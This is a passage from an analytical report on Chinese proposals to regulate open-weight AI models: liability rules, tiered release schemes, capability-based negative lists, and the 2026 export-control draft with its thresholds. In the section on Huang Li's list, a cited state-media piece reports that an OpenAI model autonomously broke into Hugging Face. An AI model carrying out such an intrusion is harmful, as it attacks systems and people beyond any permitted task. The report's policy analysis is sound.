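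Han's explanation suggests a compromise. Han describes the exemption as covering the free *provision* of open-source AI, and says the law should still cover development that leads to a product for the public. On this reading, the company would not have to register its model, because registration is a provider's duty. As a developer, it would still have to build in security measures and carry out yearly assessments. This division is sensible but hard to find in Article 95, which excludes the AI itself.

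The literal wording favours the exemption, and the result would be odd. Under the rules on critical AI, a company that kept its largest model on its own servers would have to register, assess the model every year and report incidents. It could avoid all these duties by releasing the weights to everyone, even though it could then no longer withdraw the model.

This conflict mattered less in March 2024, when the best open models were well behind the best closed ones. By September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, was reporting that China was open-sourcing its best models. A complete exemption would now cover some of the models that the critical-AI category was designed for. The drafters could fix this by adding "except for critical AI" to the exemption, but they would then have to decide which duties a publisher of weights can realistically perform.

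### Responsibility from publisher to downstream developer

Under Article 90, if a product derived from a foundation model breaks the law and harms someone, the product's developer, provider or user is liable. The foundation model's provider shares that liability only if it knew or should have known about the illegal activity and failed to take the necessary measures. Providers of open-source foundation models are exempt from this shared liability.

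Cheng defends this approach by pointing to the length of the AI supply chain, which runs from data suppliers to companies that generate content, distribution platforms and consumers. Legislation at the time tended to put liability on service providers, who in Cheng's view have too little technical control to bear all of it. Cheng therefore recommends clear rules for dividing liability between foundation models and the products built on them, and an exemption for open-source models.

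Zhang's essay is a little stricter. Zhang would also hold the downstream party liable, including when the foundation model is open-source, but argues that foundation-model providers should keep an "appropriate" duty of care. Zhang doesn't explain what that duty would require of open-source publishers. Under Article 90, a publisher would not share liability for fraud even if it knew a fraud ring was using its model. The publisher couldn't take back the weights, but it could stop giving the ring technical support or close the ring's account on a developer forum. A narrower exemption could excuse publishers only from measures they cannot take.

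The exemption in Article 90 doesn't cover a publisher's own failures. Where the law applies, Article 86 makes developers and providers liable for harm if they neglected their duties. Under Article 85, the provider of critical AI must prove it was not at fault. Wang and colleagues present this reversed burden of proof as an extra safeguard for high-risk uses, while ordinary AI keeps the usual fault-based rule. A publisher of critical open weights would therefore want good records of its testing, unless Article 95 exempts it completely.

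Suppose a software company downloads a free model, trains it further on medical records and sells it to hospitals to sort emergency patients. The tool rates a patient with a heart attack as non-urgent, and the patient dies. The tool affects people's lives, so it is very likely critical AI, and the software company must prove that it was not at fault. The hospital is liable if it used the tool carelessly, and medical staff may use AI decisions only as a reference under Article 72. The publisher of the base model does not share the software company's liability, even if the publisher knew about the product.

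This allocation fits the Hangzhou Internet Court's ruling against the platform behind the Ultraman images. According to Just Security, companies that modify open models for commercial use are likely to face stricter liability in China. The Scholars' Draft would reinforce that trend while protecting the original publisher of the model.

The Scholars' Draft sets out roles for developers, providers and users, with no separate role for sites that only host model files. Under Article 87, when a rights holder complains about a user, an AI service provider must pass on the complaint and act promptly, for instance by blocking prompts or closing the account. These measures suit a chatbot. A download site could remove a model's page but could not block prompts on copies running elsewhere. If such a site counts as a provider at all, it would need a procedure designed for files.

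Contracts would be another weak point. Article 90 requires the developer of a foundation model to sign an agreement or standard contract with those who build on it, setting out permitted uses, risk handling and liability, and makes no exception for open-source models. A licence on the download page might count as a standard contract, but downloaders are often anonymous, and some will pass modified versions to others. Just Security notes that open-source models can carry different and sometimes conflicting licence terms as people modify and redistribute them. By the third or fourth version, it may be hard to tell which restrictions still bind the user.

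Article 41 would also require developers and providers, including downstream companies, to check regularly for vulnerabilities in the open-source frameworks they depend on. Just Security cites PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used AI software libraries, as examples. An attacker who compromises one of them can reach many systems at once, including those of companies that never changed the model.

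### Permits or graded duties

The Model Law would require a permit before anyone developed or provided AI on its negative list. Under the Scholars' Draft, developers could go ahead without one and would take on extra duties once the authorities had designated their system as critical. Wang and colleagues favourably describe this as a flexible, notification-based system that reduces the early burden on innovators.

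The Scholars' Draft requires licences for self-driving vehicles, and its Article 49 requires a licence whenever another law or administrative regulation demands one. The State Council could therefore introduce a licence for publishing certain model weights without changing the draft. Article 95 might not prevent this, because the licence would come from a separate regulation.

In the same collection of essays, Zhou Hui defends the Model Law's negative list as clearer than grading. Zhou argues that unclear grading criteria would make it harder for companies to plan and would raise their compliance costs. Zhou also explains that, for AI not on the list, version 2.0 requires a filing only from services above a certain number of users, which exempts smaller services and those that only do research and development. This is lighter than version 1.0 and would spare many small open-source projects.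 Zhang argues that grading frees ordinary developers from the heavier duties and can change with the technology.

Zhou's argument depends on a clear list, which doesn't exist yet, and Zhang's depends on thresholds that the draft leaves blank. For a closed model, the choice between a permit system and duties that begin with designation is largely about cost, since the regulator can still impose conditions after launch. For open weights, a permit system lets the regulator stop a release, while duties that begin with designation may come too late. The Scholars' Draft would handle open models better if designation could happen before the upload, at least for models whose developers already know they are above the compute threshold.

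Zhang has since become less insistent on a single statute. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, Zhang argued in two newspaper essays that China's AI legislation was evolving rather than stalling, and that AI required updates across the legal system, such as changes to the Road Traffic Safety Law. If China takes that route, lawmakers will have to decide in each law whether those who publish free models get special treatment, instead of relying on one general exemption for open-source AI.

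## Which models do some scholars want kept from open release?

Huang Li would forbid developers from publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, would in principle keep "core" technology bearing on national security from open release. Both proposals date from 2026, and neither has legal force. They go further than the Model Law, which would let a developer apply for a permit, and the Scholars' Draft, which doesn't bar any release.

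Huang worries about what people could do with a dangerous model, in China or elsewhere. Chen's scheme also includes export controls, which can restrict a model that is valuable but not dangerous. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Cheung and Wang (2026) treat both proposals as part of one trend towards tiered governance. But the two proposals would not necessarily hold back the same models.

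### Chen Bing's three tiers

Chen presented the scheme in May 2026 at a roundtable on open-source governance. The Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court, which hears appeals in patent and other technical cases, convened the discussion and published it. As Cheung and Wang report them, the tiers are:

1. basic and general-purpose open-source technology, which needs a filing
2. strategic and frontier open-source technology, which needs a security assessment and is subject to export controls
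3. core technology bearing on national security, which in principle stays closed, or which developers may open only in a limited way within a strictly controlled scope.

These labels describe how important a technology is, but they come with no compute threshold or capability test. They also overlap, because the most capable language models are general-purpose and so, on a literal reading, belong in the first tier as well as the second. Chen may use "general-purpose" to mean technology in common use, in which case a model would move down a tier as other models caught up with it.

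The line between the second and third tiers matters more because it largely determines whether a developer can hope for approval. The phrase "bearing on national security" does little to define that line. Cheung and Wang describe Beijing's idea of security as broad and closely tied to development and sovereignty. Under that idea, officials could call a model "core" because an important industry depended on it, even if nobody could do much harm with it.

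The first tier of Chen's scheme is more demanding than it looks, because it would require a filing from developers who publish weights but run no public service. These developers probably don't have to file anything under the Interim Measures. Many of the models that developers have built on Alibaba's Qwen series are small variations on the same files. If everyone in China who posted such a variation had to file, the regulator would receive a large number of filings for nearly identical models. Exempting small modifications would prevent this, but a small modification can remove a model's refusals. Cheung and Wang's own summary of where Beijing is heading is more lenient, with basic capabilities released freely.

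In the second tier, the security assessment and the export control could lead to different decisions. A tester might find that a model offers no serious help to criminals, but a trade official might still refuse to allow its export. Export licensing is also poorly suited to open weights. An official normally considers a known recipient and a stated use, but a developer who posts weights exports them to everyone at once. The official would have to approve every foreign user in advance or refuse them all.

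The third tier leaves room for limited release, which could mean giving the files to selected hospitals, banks or laboratories under contract. That would no longer be open release in the ordinary sense, and it would work only as long as no recipient leaked the files. Cheung and Wang cite a July 2026 Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and that officials had also suggested using the National Security Law against people who leak or steal AI technology.

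Cheung and Wang don't say which body would assign models to tiers. The duties suggest that at least two would be involved, since the internet regulator handles today's algorithm filings and the Ministry of Commerce handles export licences. A laboratory with a borderline model could then get conflicting answers from them.

The court's role gave Chen's scheme an audience, but publishing a discussion doesn't commit the judges to anything in it. The Supreme People's Court set out its formal position on 7 September 2026, in an opinion on how to try disputes involving AI. According to the court's newspaper, in *以人为本智能向善* (2026), judges deciding on the liability of those involved in open-source software should consider the licence's type and restrictions, the safety measures taken and how much the developer disclosed, and should grant suitable exemptions. They may find no liability where someone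 provided free, open-source code modules and publicly explained their functions and security risks.

That last rule is very close to Article 71 in version 2.0 of the Model Law. The similarity suggests that wording from an expert draft can reach official guidance without an AI law. But the opinion concerns who pays after harm has occurred. Judges can't create release tiers by interpreting liability rules, so Chen's proposal would need support from legislators or ministries.

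### Huang Li's list of dangerous capabilities

In 开源大模型的不确定风险治理 ("Governing the uncertain risks of open-source large models"), Huang calls on the government to draw up a negative list of models that should not be open-sourced because they carry national security risks. According to Cheung and Wang, the list would include models whose weights someone could use to work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, and models whose published parameters someone could use to find system vulnerabilities. Huang's article came out of research supported by a major project of the National Social Science Fund.

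In 2024, Zhou Hui had also recommended a negative list for open-source models, and the Model Law has one for AI in general. A listing triggers a permit procedure under the Model Law, while under Huang's proposal it rules out publishing the weights. The developer could presumably still offer the model as a hosted service, where it can refuse requests and cut off users.

Huang's list has an advantage over a compute threshold because it is based on what models can do. It would include the small virology model from the first section, which a threshold could miss, and leave out a very large model that turned out to be harmless. Developers would also know what the government was worried about, which they couldn't learn from Article 50 of the Scholars' Draft or Chen's labels.

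However, the number of models barred would depend on how regulators read "could be used". A general model that has learned chemistry from textbooks will give some help to almost anyone with a chemistry question, whether their purpose is good or bad. If any help were enough, the government would have to bar nearly every capable model from open release. A workable rule needs a comparison, such as how much more a person can do with the model than with a library, a search engine and the models already available.

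Fu, Jia and Peng (2026) argue in *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究* that open-sourcing AI has not created "incremental risk", meaning danger beyond what already exists. They say regulators should build governance around incremental risk instead of treating open-source AI as a separate, static object of regulation. Regulators could apply this test to Huang's list without accepting that open-sourcing has added no risk so far.

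However, regulators could miss a gradual increase in risk if they always compare a new model with the latest one available for download. Each release might give only slightly more help with a dangerous task than the last, and so pass the test, but after ten releases the total increase may be large. Regulators would need a fixed baseline, such as what a person with a given level of training could do without AI.

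Software vulnerabilities are the harder of Huang's two categories, partly because it isn't clear what the category covers. Huang probably means models that help people find flaws in other systems. The category could also cover weaknesses in the model itself, but anyone can look for those in published parameters, so it would then include every open model. Even the narrower reading is broad, because finding flaws is part of ordinary programming, and a model that writes good code will usually be fairly good at spotting bad code.

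Defenders need the same skills as attackers, and an incident in July 2026 became a favourite example of this in China. *模型开源，力破西方偏见* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, describes how an OpenAI model autonomously broke into Hugging Face, the model download site. The site's security team had more than ten thousand attack logs to analyse and ran into repeated obstacles with commercial models. It then installed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines and finished the analysis within hours. Reading attack logs is different from discovering vulnerabilities, but both require knowledge of how attacks work. A broad ban on open release could easily have kept GLM-5.2 from the security team.

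This objection is much weaker for the weapons category. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask a model for help making components of biological weapons, and researchers who study dangerous pathogens mostly work in institutions that could get supervised access. Huang's list would be easier to defend if it barred publication for the weapons category but allowed more flexible measures for software vulnerabilities, such as delayed release or early access for defenders.

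### What if the tests underestimate a model?

Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, objects to grading models at all. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, Liu discussed a scheme that sorts models into A, B and C, with restricted access to the strongest, conditional access to the middle group and free access to the weakest. According to China Youth Daily's *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (2026), Liu called the scheme flawed because people may be underestimating today's models, and in a few years better post-training (further training after the main run) may bring out abilities nobody has seen yet. Liu would look for solutions outside the model, in laws and industry norms.

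Alibaba would be among the first companies restricted by such a scheme, but the technical point is sound. Grading could still be useful, because if tests tend to underestimate models, a regulator could leave a wider safety margin, which would make the rules stricter. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds the same uncertainty more worrying. It warns that regulators who can't measure danger reliably may misjudge a model, and that any open model they wrongly let through will spread worldwide.

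*颠覆性技术开源模式的伦理治理挑战*, an article on the ethics of open-sourcing AI and synthetic biology, recommends risk grades that change over time. For open weights, such changes work well only when the grade is lowered. A regulator can allow the release of a withheld model once defences have improved or the fear has proved exaggerated. If a published model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, raising its grade does nothing about the existing copies. This favours caution with models close to being dangerous, although honest users then have to wait longer for them.

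Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, told the same conference that companies already analyse their models and limit the capabilities of those they release openly. A developer could, for instance, publish a version that is poor at a listed task and keep the full version on its servers. This would meet Huang's aims only if outsiders couldn't cheaply train the missing ability back in.

### The argument for keeping weights open

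Other scholars start with what China would lose by holding models back. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *从代码开源到权重开放*, argue that Chinese companies' open weights serve national strategy by protecting sovereignty, spreading Chinese technology and the standards that come with it, and taking advantage of how US law treats published material. Zhang Huibin is a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law.

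Under the sovereignty argument, a ministry or bank that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, uses a system nobody in China can inspect, and can lose service whenever the supplier chooses. Switching to a Chinese closed model solves the first two problems, but the user still depends on a supplier. An organisation that holds the weights can run the model offline indefinitely and train it further on classified data. Cheung and Wang report that at the May roundtable Gu Lingyun of Peking University similarly called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". But Gu also worried that neither the developer nor the regulator can track the files once people have modified and shared them.

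This is a good argument for having the weights, but a weaker one for publishing them. A developer could give a bank the files under a contract that lets it use them permanently, and the bank would be just as safe from losing access. Chen's third tier, which allows limited release in a controlled scope, could therefore protect sovereignty fairly well. Smaller organisations would lose more, because a provincial school or a start-up is unlikely to be approved to receive the files.

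The argument about standards does require publishing models worldwide. Zhang expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and thinks it more sustainable and persuasive than exporting the rules alone. Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make a similar recommendation in *全球大模型开源战略的动因、影响与应对策略探析*, a study supported by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They want China to use the current opportunity to spread open-source technology abroad and to widen the channels through which its AI technologies and rules reach other countries.

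It is less clear that open models spread governance rules. A government that builds on Qwen gets used to its formats and tools, and switching later would cost money. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a recent model on Qwen. But users can retrain the model to follow local rules, and that freedom is one of the main attractions of open weights. Open models therefore seem much more likely to spread technical standards than governance norms.

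The third argument concerns US export law. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences worldwide for the weights of advanced closed models, but not for published weights. It withdrew the rule two days before it was to take effect, and Cheung and Wang, writing in August 2026, found no replacement. Zhang and Xu point out that uploading weights to a platform such as Hugging Face still counts as publication under US law, so Chinese models can spread freely from there. They see this as a technological spillover that American regulators find hard to block.

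However, a country can also restrict imports of models. By July 2026, the debate in Washington had moved towards banning open-weight models by country of origin or requiring labels that show where they were made. Yuyuan Tantian reported that the founders of nearly 200 American start-ups had written to the US government to warn against a ban on Chinese models. A ban would have limited effect because the files are already on many American machines, but it could keep large companies from using them. Zhang and Xu's argument holds for US export controls but is much weaker for an import ban.

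They also see open weights as a way to offset US chip restrictions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers elsewhere can improve a published model with their own hardware, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to run it well. This benefit is also greatest for the best models, because few people will bother to improve a mediocre one.

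Zhang and Xu want open release to be governed by rules. They think the licences of open-weight models have departed from the traditional spirit of open source, so the name no longer fits, and they call for better law, infrastructure and community governance to keep the technology "independent and controllable". Cheung and Wang count Zhang Huibin, along with Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, among the experts who favour tiered and classified regulation. Support for open release is compatible with tiered regulation if openness is the default and the tiers mark exceptions to it. The exceptions would have to be few, because if officials held back every model good enough to attract foreign users, Chinese standards would have little chance to spread abroad, and China would be blocking the spillover that US regulators could not.

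### How state media presented tiering

On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot AI uploaded the weights of its Kimi K3 model, Yuyuan Tantian published an explanation of tiering for a general audience. Most of the piece defends open source against American criticism. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called open models a "very dangerous path", and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who compared releasing large ones to selling nuclear weapons in shops. In reply, it cites the Hugging Face incident, in which a closed model carried out an attack and an open one helped to investigate it.

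In the piece, an unnamed person with long experience in AI policy research proposes tiers of openness. Under this proposal, basic capabilities can be open, some frontier capabilities can be open in a limited way, and commercial services can stay closed. High-risk capabilities would need access controls and safety tests. The person also says developers should assess dangerous capabilities before release, and that there should be arrangements afterward for disclosing vulnerabilities, reporting serious incidents and governing modified versions.

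This proposal is milder than Huang's or Chen's. It would put high-risk capabilities behind access controls, but it doesn't propose a category of technology that must stay in China. The piece says that regulators should look first at a model's capabilities and risks, not its country of origin. It adds that openness doesn't mean China wants every capability to spread unconditionally.

Their purpose was partly diplomatic. They describe the next great divide as between indiscriminate blockade and tiered governance, which presents tiering as China's reasonable alternative to an American ban. That gives the Chinese government a reason to praise tiers whether or not it plans to impose any at home. It also makes Chen's second tier awkward to defend, because an export control that held back a safe model for its value would restrict the model because of where it was made, which is what Yuyuan Tantian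 criticised the Americans for.

A few weeks later, the same broadcaster celebrated the release of Kimi K3 in *焦点访谈｜开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026), an episode of its current affairs programme Focus Interview. The episode called K3 the world's largest open model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and presented openness as the core attitude behind Chinese open models. The two items could reflect the same policy if officials considered K3 safe enough to publish. But the episode makes it hard to read Yuyuan Tantian's piece as a warning that restrictions on models in K3's class were close.

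Companies also decide for themselves which models to publish, and their choices can look like tiering from outside. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold access to it, and according to Cheung and Wang, its technical team and management disagreed over how much to release. In August 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen 3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and then released it openly. A company that keeps a model closed to earn money has not assessed whether it is dangerous, so these decisions are poor evidence of where a safety line should go.

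### Preventing misuse or keeping an advantage

The table compares what would bring a model under control in each proposal and why.

| Proposal | What triggers control | Duty that follows | Who decides | Main interest protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Bing | Importance: basic, frontier or core technology | Filing; security assessment and export control; no release or limited release | Unspecified; the duties suggest several regulators | National security and technological advantage |
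| Huang Li | Help with biological or chemical weapons, or with finding system vulnerabilities | No publication of weights | The government, through a negative list | Public safety and national security |
| Zhang and Xu | Grades as exceptions to openness, with no specific threshold | Graded rules, alongside support for open weights | Unspecified | Sovereignty and technological advantage |
| Yuyuan Tantian | High-risk capability | Tests before release, access controls, incident reporting | Unspecified | Public safety, with wide access |

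Chen and Huang both use the term "national security" in their proposals, but much of the difference between the proposals lies in what they mean by it. For Huang, it means that nobody should get a tool for building weapons or breaking into systems. For Chen, it can also mean that a rival state shouldn't get a technology China depends on or leads in.

The virology model is small and cheap, so if the laboratory also trained it with well-known methods, a foreign competitor would learn almost nothing from it. An official protecting China's technological lead could therefore allow its release, but one trying to prevent misuse would block it.

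Kimi K3 shows the reverse. Focus Interview reported that the model designed a chip of four square millimetres, with more than a million computing units, from one simple prompt. Such work usually takes several experienced engineers. An official who wanted to keep valuable technology at home would have good reason to hesitate over that release, whereas chip design isn't in either of Huang's categories. (K3's skill at programming might bring it into the vulnerabilities category, if regulators read that broadly.)

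Moonshot also published a technical report and three of its training methods. These may be more useful to a competitor than the weights, because they help in building the next model, but they would be of little use to a criminal who only wants to run the current one. A rule to protect technological advantage would therefore have to cover papers and code as well as weights, and would interfere much more with ordinary research. Huang's bar on publishing weights would not cover the papers.

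Some models would worry both an official trying to prevent misuse and one trying to protect a national advantage. A model that found serious flaws in widely used software faster than any human team would be dangerous in the wrong hands and valuable to a state. But the two officials would want different restrictions. To prevent misuse, the developer has to keep the weights from criminals in China and abroad, while protecting an advantage only requires keeping them from foreigners, and wide use by Chinese companies would be welcome. Cheung and Wang's summary of the trend has the most sensitive models "confined to only domestic use", which would help protect an advantage but do little to prevent misuse. Models that can be downloaded publicly can't be confined this way, since a file that any Chinese user can copy will soon be abroad.

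The aims also depend in different ways on how China's models compare with those of the United States. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of China's best models changes little now, because most people lack the hardware to run them on a scale that would threaten national security, and the United States, which has the hardware, already has stronger models. This is persuasive as a point about technological advantage. If Chinese models became stronger than American ones, however, the same reasoning would favour withholding their weights.

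That argument is much weaker when applied to misuse. K3's parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far too much for a home computer, but a small group could rent servers that hold them. The group might need only a few useful answers, rather than a service for millions of users. Stronger American models don't remove the danger either if their developers keep them behind filters and can close suspicious accounts. The misuse risk depends on whether someone can already get equally dangerous help without those controls.

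The two aims would also call for restrictions of different lengths. A technological lead usually shrinks as competitors catch up, so an export restriction on a particular model could sensibly expire after a year or two. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous, however old it is, until there are better defences against that weapon. A single tier covering both kinds of model would tend to restrict the valuable ones for too long or release the dangerous ones too early.

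Legislators could avoid this by giving the two aims separate rules, each with its own test and authority. A developer would then know whether it had to show that its model was safe or that releasing it wouldn't harm China's position. Chen's second tier applies both requirements to every frontier model. This is simpler to write, but a laboratory whose model passed a demanding safety test could still be refused permission to release it, for reasons unrelated to safety that it could not fix by improving the model.

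The releases of 2026 don't reveal which aim matters more to the government. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing could have stopped the publication of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, by legal or other means, so it evidently didn't consider the risk unacceptable. Officials may have thought that the models were too weak to be dangerous or that the gains in influence outweighed what competitors would learn. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for better measures against "loss of control". This sounds like a safety concern, but Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, notes that "control" here means more than preventing an AI system from going rogue.

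The Ministry of Commerce, in its meetings with the companies that month, and the government, in its draft of October 2026, both approached the question through trade and export control. Governments have long used export controls for safety too, to keep weapons materials from dangerous buyers abroad, so their use here doesn't establish the government's motive. However, relying on export controls limits what the rules can achieve, because they don't restrict a person in China who downloads a dangerous model from a Chinese site.

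## What thresholds has the government proposed?

In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The Financial Times ran a similar story on 21 July. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reported that regulators were asking the companies how to limit transfers overseas. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported that the proposals also covered training data and chip designs.

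Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the talks began in June and included the state planning agency. Officials had not yet decided anything, and the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. The only written proposal came from a roundtable of legal scholars, presumably the one where Chen Bing presented three tiers, so it is hard to tell whether officials themselves ever favoured the strictest option.

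On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce (商务部) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a text that was milder towards open models and much more precise. Announcement No. 48 proposes adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The technology behind a large model would need an export licence if the model used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world. However, a developer that publishes its weights would get the licence more or less automatically.

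### A draft catalogue and a duty already in force

The catalogue has two parts, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its translation of the July 2025 version. Technologies in the prohibited part may not leave China under any circumstances. Those in the restricted part, a much longer list, need an export licence, which officials grant or refuse under other laws. The catalogue is in effect a negative list, meaning that it names only the technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Of the 40 additions, the ministries would prohibit 14 and restrict 26.

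Export control also gave the ministries a way to act without an AI law, because export licences, unlike the scholars' licensing tiers, already have a basis in national law. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A released with the announcement, the commerce ministry's spokesperson cited Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, which lets the ministry and other departments adjust the list. They only have to add an entry to bring large models under a licence.

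The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November. The thresholds in it have no force until the ministries adopt a revised catalogue.

A second part of the announcement took effect on the day of publication. Anyone who exports a technology named in the draft must first register the export on the commerce ministry's online system, and this duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that had begun but were not finished. A company has to register when it:

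1. transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad
2. licenses Chinese technology for use abroad
3. comes under a foreign owner or controller, if it holds the technology
4. does anything else for which the ministry requires registration by notice.

The third situation resembles the recent dispute over Manus, an AI agent developed in China. Its developer moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced in December that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and in April 2026 ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Nanfengchuang's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a magazine article on the draft, argues that this case did a lot to turn China's AI export controls into a standing system.

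Open weights most likely fall under the second situation, because a model on a download site comes with a licence that lets anyone use it, including people abroad. But officials evidently designed the registration form for contracts between two companies. It has fields for the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected value of the export, and the ministry usually wants a separate entry for each recipient. A developer who posts weights publicly can't name the recipients or list the countries, and the value of the export is zero.

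Registration is closer to a filing than a licence, because the announcement sets no waiting period and lists no grounds for refusal. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is covered, which is harder when the test is a world ranking than when it is an easily checked parameter count.

The law firm Han Kun, in *AI 企业出海（三）* (2026), describes two parallel systems that only partly overlap. The catalogue belongs to the rules on technology trade, while the Export Control Law covers "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. A model could in principle be registered under the first system and still need permission under the second.

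### The three tests and the arithmetic

Nanfengchuang's article lists the three tests and says a model is restricted if it meets any one of them. The third test is capability at a globally leading level, which the article defines as the top ten. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), which ifeng republished, gives the same figures and says that clear numbers save companies from guessing what regulators want.

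The first two tests pick out different models because many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which only a small share of the parameters is used for any one token. The parameter test, as Chinese commentators apply it, counts all the parameters, while training compute depends on the number of active ones, through the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D from the first section.

Take a hypothetical model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 40 trillion tokens:

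C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is well over the parameter threshold, but its training used only about an eighth of the 10^26 FLOP compute threshold. To reach that threshold, its developer would have to train it on about 333 trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as it used.

Now take a "dense" model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 400 billion parameters and 45 trillion tokens of training data:

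C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This model passes the compute threshold but has only a fifth of the parameters needed to pass the other threshold. Its developer used nine times as much compute as the first model's developer to produce a model file one-seventh the size. The table also includes the small virology model from the first section.

| Hypothetical model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | 10^26 FLOP? | 2 trillion parameters? |
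|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 2.8 trillion | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Dense | 400 billion | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Virology model | 30 billion | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

Meeting one test is enough, so the first two models would need a licence. The virology model falls below the compute threshold by a factor of more than 50.

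Unlike the other tests, the top-ten test depends on how a model compares with others worldwide. Strong American releases therefore push Chinese models down the ranking and out of the restricted category. A model could be tenth when its developer registers it in March and fourteenth in June, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Neither Nanfengchuang nor Yuyuan Tantian names the ranking that officials would use, and different rankings put models in different orders. A company with a model near the cutoff would have to choose a ranking without knowing whether the ministry would accept it.

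### Sensitive data, agents and hacking tools

The draft has separate rules for models trained on sensitive data, regardless of their size. It would prohibit exporting models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exporting those trained on "important data". Both terms come from the Data Security Law. Core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a lower and broader category, which ministries and local governments specify in their own catalogues.

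Under these rules, the virology model would need an export licence if the unpublished gene sequences from its partner laboratory counted as important data, even though the model is far too small to meet the other tests. If the sequences counted as core data, the model could not leave China.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes an industry researcher, Zhao Qiuyan, who describes "core large models" as prohibited and "important large models" as restricted. These labels are a little misleading, because "core" describes the data. A modest model fine-tuned by a power company on core data about the electricity grid would be prohibited, while the country's largest general model, if trained on ordinary public text, would only be restricted.

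The data rules cover models that "provide services" after training on such data, so someone who only uploads the weights could argue that the rules don't apply. Publishers of weights can argue the same about the Interim Measures. The argument seems weak for the data rules, because they are meant to keep the data from leaving China and an outsider would look for it in the weights.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, get thresholds of their own. According to Nanfengchuang, any of the following would make agent technology restricted:

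- planning that breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on the steps
- coordination of at least 60 agents at once, with 85% consistency and no more than twice the time a single agent would need
- use of at least 200 outside tools, with the right choice of tool 90% of the time and 90% success when three or more tools work together.

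The agent thresholds are based on measured results, so a company can't work them out from its training records, as it can with the model thresholds. The results also depend on the tasks, since an agent that succeeds on 90% of the steps in booking a trip may fail on most of the steps in repairing a database. The same agent technology would move from restricted to prohibited if it was exclusively or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Agents usually consist of a model and the software around it, so a developer that published both might have to check the agent thresholds even if the model was well below 2 trillion parameters.

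Two further entries concern hacking. The draft would prohibit the export of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The second entry largely overlaps with the vulnerabilities category on Huang Li's list.

### Which Chinese models meet the tests?

Nanfengchuang applied the tests to four well-known models. In August, TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* put Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters. This is well above the figure given earlier for Qwen 3.8 Max, but both figures exceed the threshold.

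| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Test met | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Parameters | Yes |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion or more | Parameters | Yes |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Top ten | Yes |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameter count is a fifth below the threshold, so the model falls into the restricted category only because it ranks in the top ten.

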